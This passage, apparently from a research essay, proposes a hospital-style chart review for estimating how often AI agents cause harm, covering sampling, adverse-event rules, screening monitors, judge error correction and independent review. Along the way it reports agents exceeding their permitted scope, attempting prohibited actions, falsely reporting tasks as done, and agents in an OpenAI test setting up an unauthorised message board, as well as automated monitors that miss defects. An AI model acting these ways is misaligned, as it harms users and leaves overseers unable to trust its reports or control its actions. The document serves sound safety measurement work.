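Yan took one precaution that the hospital teams could have used. For each episode, Yan described only the action and scored how much damage it could have done before recording the damage it did. This limits the effect of hindsight, which the Australian team suspected in its own ratings of preventability. The separate scores also show how often luck or a backup limited the damage. In 13 of the 30 episodes, the action could have exposed passwords, reached outside systems or done irreversible damage, but only five episodes had documented effects in the two most serious categories.

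### How the reviews compare with the hospital method

| Review | How cases were chosen | How the screen was tested | Who judged | Did it count actual harm? | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian hospital study | Random sample in two states | A physician read 413 cleared records | Two physicians for every flagged record | Yes | 14,179 admissions |
| Tang and colleagues | Volunteers' public logs | Annotators rated its completeness in 30 sessions | A model, with two people checking samples | Partly, if the developer complained | 20,574 sessions |
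| Luo and colleagues | An existing pool of logs | Experts read only flagged segments | Two experts for every flagged segment | No, needless caution | 18,922 sessions |
| Do and colleagues | Random runs of set tasks | No screen | Three people for each of 200 runs | No, actions beyond the task | 200 runs |
| OpenAI's monitor | Nearly all internal sessions | Compared with employees' reports | A model, then staff for serious alerts | No, suspicious behaviour | Tens of millions of sessions |
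| Al Hasan and Biswas | Public reports | People read only flagged reports | Three people, after joint training | Yes, as users described it | None |
| Yan | Reports chosen for their detail | One person read the top-ranked reports | One person | Yes, as users described it | None |

The last two columns show a trade-off. Reviews that report how many sessions they covered contain little information about what happened after those sessions ended, while collections of public reports describe the aftermath but not how many sessions it came from. In a hospital, one record supplied both, because an injured patient usually stayed or came back, and somebody wrote it down.

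Baumann and colleagues have partly closed this gap for computer code. The recording software behind SWE-chat links each session, line by line, to the code that the developer finally saved, so researchers can see how much of the agent's code was kept. By September 2026 the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and 59% of the code that agents had produced survived into the saved version. Tang and colleagues quote 44% from the earlier release of about 6,000 sessions. Better agents, changes in the analysis and a different mix of volunteers could all have contributed to the difference, since developers choose whether to take part.

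Sessions missing from the dataset are another problem, as missing records were in New York. A model rated how well each session had gone, and the average was 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 10% of all sessions were missing because developers had abandoned them, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 66. If 30% were missing, it would be 51.

### What a comparison group adds

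Even with an accurate rate of harm from agents, we would not know whether people would have done better without them. The hospital studies could ignore this question because nobody was considering doing without hospitals, but for AI it is often the main question.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI on a system that checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Their 2025 paper, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the system. Independent physicians rated records from both groups and found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the system.

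The physicians in this study probably differed in strictness, as physicians do. That matters much less here than in a simple count because strictness affects both groups alike, as it did when the New York and Australian teams compared older patients with younger ones. The comparison could still mislead if the groups were poorly matched, and it counted errors, most of which may have done the patient no lasting harm. The system also advised a clinician who made the decisions, unlike an agent, which acts on its own.

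SWE-chat comes closest to such a comparison in agent logs. Baumann and colleagues ran a program that looks for security weaknesses on the code before and after each change. When the agent wrote virtually all the code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many weaknesses per line as developers did when they wrote all of it themselves. The program applied the same rules to both, so strictness cannot explain the difference. But the developers chose when to leave the work to the agent. They may have chosen throwaway projects where security hardly mattered, or unfamiliar tasks where they would have made many mistakes themselves.

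## How a chart review of agent logs could be designed

None of the reviews so far counted harm in a random sample of ordinary agent sessions, but a team could do so by adapting the hospital procedure. The design below is an illustration, and its rules and numbers are original except where a source is named.

Suppose a company that sells an office agent lets an outside team study the 10 million sessions from one year of use. The team draws 2,000 customers, each with a chance of selection proportional to its number of sessions, and then draws ten sessions at random from each. This gives every session the same 1 in 500 chance of selection. Sessions from the same customer tend to be similar, so ten sessions from each of 2,000 customers carry more information than 1,000 from each of 20.

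### What would count as an adverse event

An agent adverse event would have to pass the same three tests as a medical one:

- Someone suffered a loss that neither the user nor the agent's operator intended. The person harmed may never have dealt with the agent.
- The loss was serious. It took at least four hours' work or $500 to put right, or nobody could put it right, or someone needed medical treatment.
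- The agent's action or failure to act caused the loss, rather than an existing fault or another person.

The deleted survey folder passes the second test only if nobody could quickly restore it. If a user tells the agent to delete an old project, the data loss is intentional and so fails the first test.

The threshold is in hours and dollars because people disagree about words like "serious". The two researchers who labelled severity for Tang and colleagues often disagreed. Reviewers would still need someone's estimate of the hours lost, but two reviewers with the same estimate would reach the same answer.

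The review needs to limit which failures to act count as adverse events, or reviewers could blame an agent for everything it did not prevent. Suppose a shop asks an agent to renew its website's security certificate. The agent reports that it has done so, but the renewal failed, and the site is down for a day. This counts as an adverse event caused by the agent, because the task included the renewal and a renewal would clearly have prevented the loss. It would not count if the agent had only been tidying files and had not noticed the expiry date.

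In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a definition based on the agent's conduct. They look for unsafe actions that depart from what the user wanted, when nobody attacked the agent or asked for harm. They leave out plain mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because they expect more capable agents to make fewer of them. A count of harm has to include such mistakes, because the user still loses the file.

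Their definition also includes cases that haven't hurt anyone yet. In one, an agent told to set up a restricted account on a computer weakened the login security for every account. The team would record this separately as a near miss, unless somebody broke in or an engineer spent half a day on repairs. Jones and colleagues got harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of one set of tasks, but they had reworded the instructions to bring it out, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

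### Rules to settle before anyone reads a log

Differences in counting rules explained nearly half of the gap between the Australian and American hospital rates. The team would therefore publish its own rules before the review starts:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Time window | Harm that comes to light within 90 days of the session |
| Where an event belongs | The session in which the agent acted, even if the harm appears in a later one |
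| Causation threshold | A score of at least 4 out of 6, "more likely than not" |
| Reviewers | Two, working separately; a third, also working separately, if they disagree; the majority decides |
| Main figure | Share of sessions with at least one event; the number of events as a second figure |
| Excluded | Deliberate tests by staff, harm the user wanted, complaints without a loss, needless caution |
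| Reported separately | Near misses, and harm from instructions that an outsider planted for the agent to read |

Any window will miss some harms. A 90-day window would include the loss of the survey folder, which the analyst discovered after three weeks, but not the $2,400 cloud bill, which arrived after six months. A longer window would delay the results, and the people affected would remember less.

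The team would also publish the rate at causation thresholds of 2 and 5, so that readers can compare the result with studies that use a different threshold. This would require no further review, because the reviewers have already given the scores.

Even with three reviewers, a majority vote can be unreliable when few sessions contain an adverse event. Forster and colleagues estimated that their 30 physicians individually caught between 6% and 93% of true adverse events and correctly cleared between 50% and 98% of the other cases. In their model, when three average physicians vote two to one for an adverse event, the chance that one occurred is about 85%. But nearly half of their cases were true events. If only 15% of the sessions that reach the reviewers contain an event, the chance after the same vote is roughly even. The team should therefore report how many of its events all three reviewers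 identified.

Reviewers would judge whether the agent should have avoided the harm only after confirming that harm occurred, because hospital reviewers agreed less about preventability than about whether an adverse event had occurred. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* reports a reliability of 0.14 for a single physician's preventability rating and 0.68 for the average of four physicians' ratings, where 1 is perfect. Having four reviewers rate each confirmed event would be practical, since it would take much less time than having four reviewers read every session.

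The team could also test whether a study's purpose changes what its reviewers report, which the hospital studies did not do. Before the main review, all the reviewers would read the same 200 sessions. Half the reviewers would get instructions about compensating customers, and the other half would get instructions about improving the product. The difference between the two groups' harm rates would show how much the final rate depends on the study's purpose.

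### What the logs would have to record

Reviewers can't apply these rules if the logs lack the necessary facts. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) checked what information about agents was recorded in 22 published incident reports and 102 published safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026.

Bouke wanted to know whether anyone could estimate a hazard from them, meaning the chance that an agent's next attempt takes it outside its permitted scope, given that it is still running. In this model each attempt ends the session with the task completed, a safe stop or an escape from scope, or else the agent carries on. If those chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is:

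(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

Here e is the chance of an escape at each attempt, and h is the chance at each attempt that the session ends in any of the three ways. Suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task, a 1% chance of escaping and no chance of stopping safely. Its risk of escape is 9% if it is allowed 10 attempts and 43% if it is allowed 100.

The same agent therefore looks almost five times as dangerous when it has more time. In a yearly count, the rate per session could rise even if each action became no riskier, because customers may give agents longer tasks as the agents improve. The team should report events per 1,000 actions as well as per session.

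No evaluation in the audit released everything the estimate needs:

| What the estimate needs | Evaluations that had it, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step logs, released in full | 20 |
| Safe stopping recorded as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Blocked attempts fully distinguished from successful ones | 11 |
| Running out of attempts fully distinguished from failing | 10 |
| Whether the agent knew its limit on attempts | 10, at least in part |

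The evaluations also measured attempts in 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, so their rates are not comparable.

A log needs to record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A log of only the successes would make these agents look fairly careful, although restrictions had stopped them in 20 other runs. A study of harm would count a successful attempt as harm if anyone suffered a loss, and a blocked attempt as a near miss.

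The incident reports could not supply a rate of harm either. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary use; the rest came from evaluations, training and internal tests. Nine reports did not make clear whether the agent could have finished its task within the rules. When a second reader classified the incidents, the two readers agreed poorly on that question (kappa 0.33), mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The review form for agent logs should therefore offer "the log does not show this" as an answer and define when to use it.

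Bouke's subject is agents that exceed their permissions, but an agent can do serious harm without exceeding them, as when the engineer approved the deletion of the survey folder. To learn about losses, the team would need to look outside the log, at the customer's backup and repair records and at answers to a short questionnaire sent after 90 days to the user and to the owner of any shared system that the agent changed.

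### Eight warning signs

The screen would look for these signs in every sampled session:

| Warning sign | Where it would appear |
|---|---|
| Someone restored data from a backup or reversed the agent's changes | Backup and version records |
| A user complained or asked the agent to undo something | Messages, support requests |
| The agent deleted or overwrote data that it had not created in that session | Tool calls |
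| The agent spent money, made a booking or sent a message outside the company | Tool calls |
| The agent changed passwords, permissions or who could see a file | Tool calls |
| A system that the agent had used broke down or raised a security alert within a week | Maintenance records |
| The agent's final report conflicts with the results of its tool calls | Messages, results |
| Any other sign of a loss | The whole log, the questionnaire |

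Deleting the survey folder meets the third criterion immediately, long before anyone notices the data is missing. The hot tub booking for the pregnant client meets the fourth, although every page the agent read looked harmless. Most deletions and bookings do no damage, so these two criteria might flag too many sessions to be useful. A pilot would measure how often each criterion is met and how strongly it is associated with harm. The team could then narrow the broad ones, for instance by counting only deletions of data more than a day old.

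An ordinary program can check for the signs that leave a fixed trace. Checking for the others requires reading the whole session, and with 20,000 sessions an AI model would have to do it. If that model shares the agent's blind spots, it could find no problem in sessions where the agent went wrong.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found that an automated check can fail even when the model detects the problem. They tested the ordering agent of a Singapore coffee brand, which came with its own AI judge. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the system's pass-or-fail check flagged none of the conversations.

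In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. In 114 of these notes, it described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge's form offered only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 notes went under brand voice. These notes could not have affected the result, because the pass-or-fail check responded only to crashes and a few fixed errors. In one conversation, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm an order that might contain milk, and this also went under brand voice.

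So the team should test the whole process, from the session to the reviewer, not just the model's ability to spot trouble. To reduce shared blind spots, it can use models from two developers and pass on any session that either one flags. This sends the experts more false alarms, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that people can easily dismiss those when looking for something as rare and obvious as a deleted database, and they advise designing such a search to miss as little as possible.

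Two models can still miss the same problem, so people would also have to read a random sample of the sessions that the screen did not flag.

### Estimating the rate

Suppose the screen flags 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions, and the experts find an adverse event in 300 of them. They also read 1,000 of the 18,000 cleared sessions, chosen at random, and find an event in two. The Australian team's method of estimating missed events gives:

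18,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 36 missed sessions

(300 + 36) / 20,000 = 1.7%

Each of the two events stands for 18 in the full sample, so the result depends heavily on them. The 95% confidence interval for 2 events in 1,000 sessions runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%:

| | Missed sessions | Rate of adverse events | Share of events that the screen caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 4 | 1.52% | 99% |
| Best estimate | 36 | 1.68% | 89% |
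| Upper limit | 130 | 2.15% | 70% |

The team can narrow this range by reading more of the cleared sessions. If it read 4,000 and found eight events, it would still estimate 36 missed events, but the range would be about 16 to 71, and the rate would lie between 1.58% and 1.85%. These ranges cover only the uncertainty about missed events. Random variation in which sessions the team drew would add more uncertainty, as would the similarity among sessions from the same customer. A similar effect about doubled the margin of error in the Australian study.

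The total number of agent sessions is no obstacle to a study like this, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many sessions the team draws, and hardly at all on whether they come from 10 million or 10 billion. If each reading took half an hour, reading 3,000 sessions twice would take 3,000 hours, or about ten weeks for eight people. Third readings and sessions with thousands of steps would add to this time.

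The screening model has to read all 20,000 logs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having the best models read very long logs repeatedly can cost too much, but reply that the model reads each log only a few times, whereas the agent had to call a model at every step.

### When severe harm is too rare to see

Most of the harm counted in an overall rate of 1.7% would be moderate losses. Readers might care more about severe events, such as the permanent loss of a company's customer records. The experts might find none of these, but the risk could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n sessions is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the experts found no severe events in 20,000 sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. At that limit, 1,500 of the year's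 10 million sessions would have ended in severe harm.

Even that limit assumes that the experts would have found any severe event in the 20,000 sessions, but they read only 3,000. Finding none in the 1,000 cleared sessions they read rules out a rate above 0.3% among cleared sessions. There could still be as many as 54 severe events in all 18,000 cleared sessions, so the limit for the whole sample would be about 1 in 370. To claim 1 in 6,700, the team has to show that its screen hardly ever misses severe harm. That is plausible, because someone who loses all their customer records will usually complain or look for a backup, but the team would have to test it.

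Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in about one of every 1,900 coding sessions. At that rate, a sample of 20,000 sessions would contain about 11 with such damage. If the next year's sample contained five, the team could not tell whether the drop was an improvement or chance.

### False alarms and how to correct for them

Reviewers' errors also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose that experts read all 20,000 sessions, catch 80% of the true events and correctly clear 99% of the other sessions:

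| | True rate 0.5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an event | 100 | 2,000 |
| Events the experts find | 80 | 1,600 |
| False alarms | 199 | 180 |
| Measured rate | 1.4% | 8.9% |

At a true rate of 10%, missed events and false positives nearly cancel out. At 0.5%, the measured rate is almost three times the true rate, and 71% of the reported events never happened. An agent whose true rate fell from 10% to 0.5% would be 20 times safer but would appear only about six times safer.

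With screening, the same experts would raise only about 17 false alarms among the 2,000 flagged sessions in the worked example. Mistakes matter more in the cleared sessions, where each reported event adds 18 to the estimate. An error rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 cleared sessions, so experts who reported only two events there must have been more accurate than that. Both events could still be mistakes, so more reviewers should read those two sessions than any others in the study.

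If the team knows how often its reviewers err, it can correct the rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, works backwards from the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rarer case in the table, this gives (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.5%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for results from AI judges.

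But nobody knows the specificity exactly, and when events are rare, a small error in it can badly distort the estimate. With the same measured rate of 1.4%, a specificity of 99.3% would give a true rate of 0.9%, while a specificity of 98.5% would give a rate below zero. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises the estimator for often producing negative rates and for treating the test's accuracy as certain.

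Published corrections have had this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaced negative rates with zero. This avoids reporting an impossible number, but readers may take the zero to mean that the event never happens.

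Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, discuss a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, so the one who tested positive had a large effect on the correction for test errors. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is compatible with no infections and with a rate above the original 5.3%.

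If the true rate were 0.5%, the team would need to test its reviewers on about 16,000 sessions known to be free of events to keep the standard error from this source to 0.1 points. With 1,000 such sessions, the standard error would be 0.4 points, nearly as large as the rate.

Hospital researchers had no records for which they knew the correct answer. A team studying agents could create such records by running agents on isolated computers with and without a planted hazard, as Zhou and colleagues did with their paired office tasks. The team could then mix these logs with real ones to test reviewers' accuracy. Planted harm might be easier to recognise than real harm, which would make reviewers look more accurate than they are.

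The correction also fails when a screen flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that no formula can recover the true defect rate from their system's zero flags, because the system would have flagged none whether there were 5 defects or 500.

### Sampling risky sessions more heavily

A team studying severe harm can sample more heavily from sessions where it expects to find harm, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Sessions with tasks that the agent cannot complete are one place to look. In a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents set up an unauthorised message board to help each other. Bouke calculated from the company's figures that tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely to appear on the board as tasks that models had solved.

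Suppose that 2% of the year's sessions involved either an impossible task or an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a permanent deletion. Instead of drawing 20,000 sessions from the whole year, the team draws 10,000 from this risky group and 10,000 from the rest:

| | Risky sessions | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the year | 200,000 | 9,800,000 |
| Sessions drawn | 10,000 | 10,000 |
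| Sessions that each one represents | 20 | 980 |
| True number of severe events in the year | 400 | 196 |
| Severe events expected in the sample | 20 | 0.2 |

A simple random sample of the same size would contain about one severe event, so finding 20 is a large improvement. The team would multiply the 20 events by 20 and correctly estimate about 400 severe events in the risky group.

Weighted sampling measures harm well in the sessions the team knew to target, but poorly in the ordinary ones. About four times in five, the team would find no severe event among the ordinary sessions, and its estimated total of 400 would be a third below the true 596. If it found one, that event would count as 980 and raise the total to 1,380. Finding none would still be consistent with up to 2,940 severe events among the ordinary sessions, by the rule of three.

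*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the same principle to the text that models generate. It samples outputs from a distribution in which failures are more common than in the original model, then reweights them to estimate how often the original model would fail. This method can measure much rarer failures than a log review can, but it measures what a model would write in response to chosen prompts rather than what happened to people.

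### Agents that change during the study

A company may replace its agent several times a year, so a yearly rate could describe a mixture of products that nobody uses any more. The team could instead draw about 385 sessions every week, for the same yearly total of 20,000. At a rate of 1.7%, a week's sample would contain six or seven events, too few to show a change. A quarter's sample would contain about 84, giving a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points before any allowance for missed events. The team could then detect a doubling of the rate from one quarter to the next, but not a 10% rise.

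*From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulated weekly surveys during an epidemic, used the Rogan-Gladen correction and notes that its results are reliable only if the test's accuracy stays constant. The accuracy of a screen for agent logs may change. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the rate of developers' objections fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of the objections were about agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting success. A screen that was good at finding faulty code would have missed a larger share of the problems over time.

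*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's accuracy can depend on which model it is judging. It scored accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0. When Google's Gemma 4 31B was the judge for answers to biology questions, it scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Applying one set of error rates to both models can make the worse model look better, with a narrow margin of error around the wrong result.

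The team would therefore have to read a new sample of cleared sessions for each major release to measure how often its screen misses events. It should also slip a fixed set of old sessions into each quarter's work. If reviewers find more events in those sessions than they did before, they have become stricter, and part of any rise in the rate is not due to the agent.

### Private logs and independent reviewers

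Agents' logs can be as private as hospital records, which the Australian team read with the approval of ethics committees and state health departments. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Both would help, but heavy redaction can remove the evidence reviewers need. If software had deleted all health information from the log of the hot tub booking, no reviewer could have seen the danger. Names and account numbers can usually be removed. The rest is safer if reviewers read it on the company's premises and take no copies away.

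Customers should be able to refuse review, and those who do may have more to hide or more to complain about. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 women declined the test. Edwards and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to tested women who resembled those who declined in age, education and other recorded ways, which raised the rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The method cannot adjust for unrecorded differences. But if 10% of customers refused and were harmed at twice the rate of the others, the overall rate would rise only from 1.7% to about 1.8%.

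The company that makes the agent should not judge the sessions, since it has an interest in a low count of harms. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* describes how an English review handled a similar conflict. Many of its 67 doctors already reviewed records at their own hospitals, so the researchers sent each one to hospitals where they had no connection. The doctors worked on site and could ask for laboratory reports missing from a patient's notes.

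The English team had an expert discuss every death that a reviewer thought avoidable, to guard against false alarms. Checking only positive findings can lower the count but never raise it, so a review of agent logs should also recheck an equal number of sessions in which the reviewers found no harm.

The outside reviewers should draw the sample themselves from a complete list of sessions, so that the company does not choose what they see. The company should not learn which sessions they drew until the logs are safely stored. It could correct errors of fact, for example by showing that a backup existed, but would have no say in the verdicts. The contract should guarantee publication of the rate and of the number of sessions at each stage of the review, even if the company can withhold individual cases.

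If two companies took part, the same reviewers could read both sets of logs in a common format, without knowing which company's agent produced each log. The comparison of harm rates would then be more trustworthy than either rate alone.
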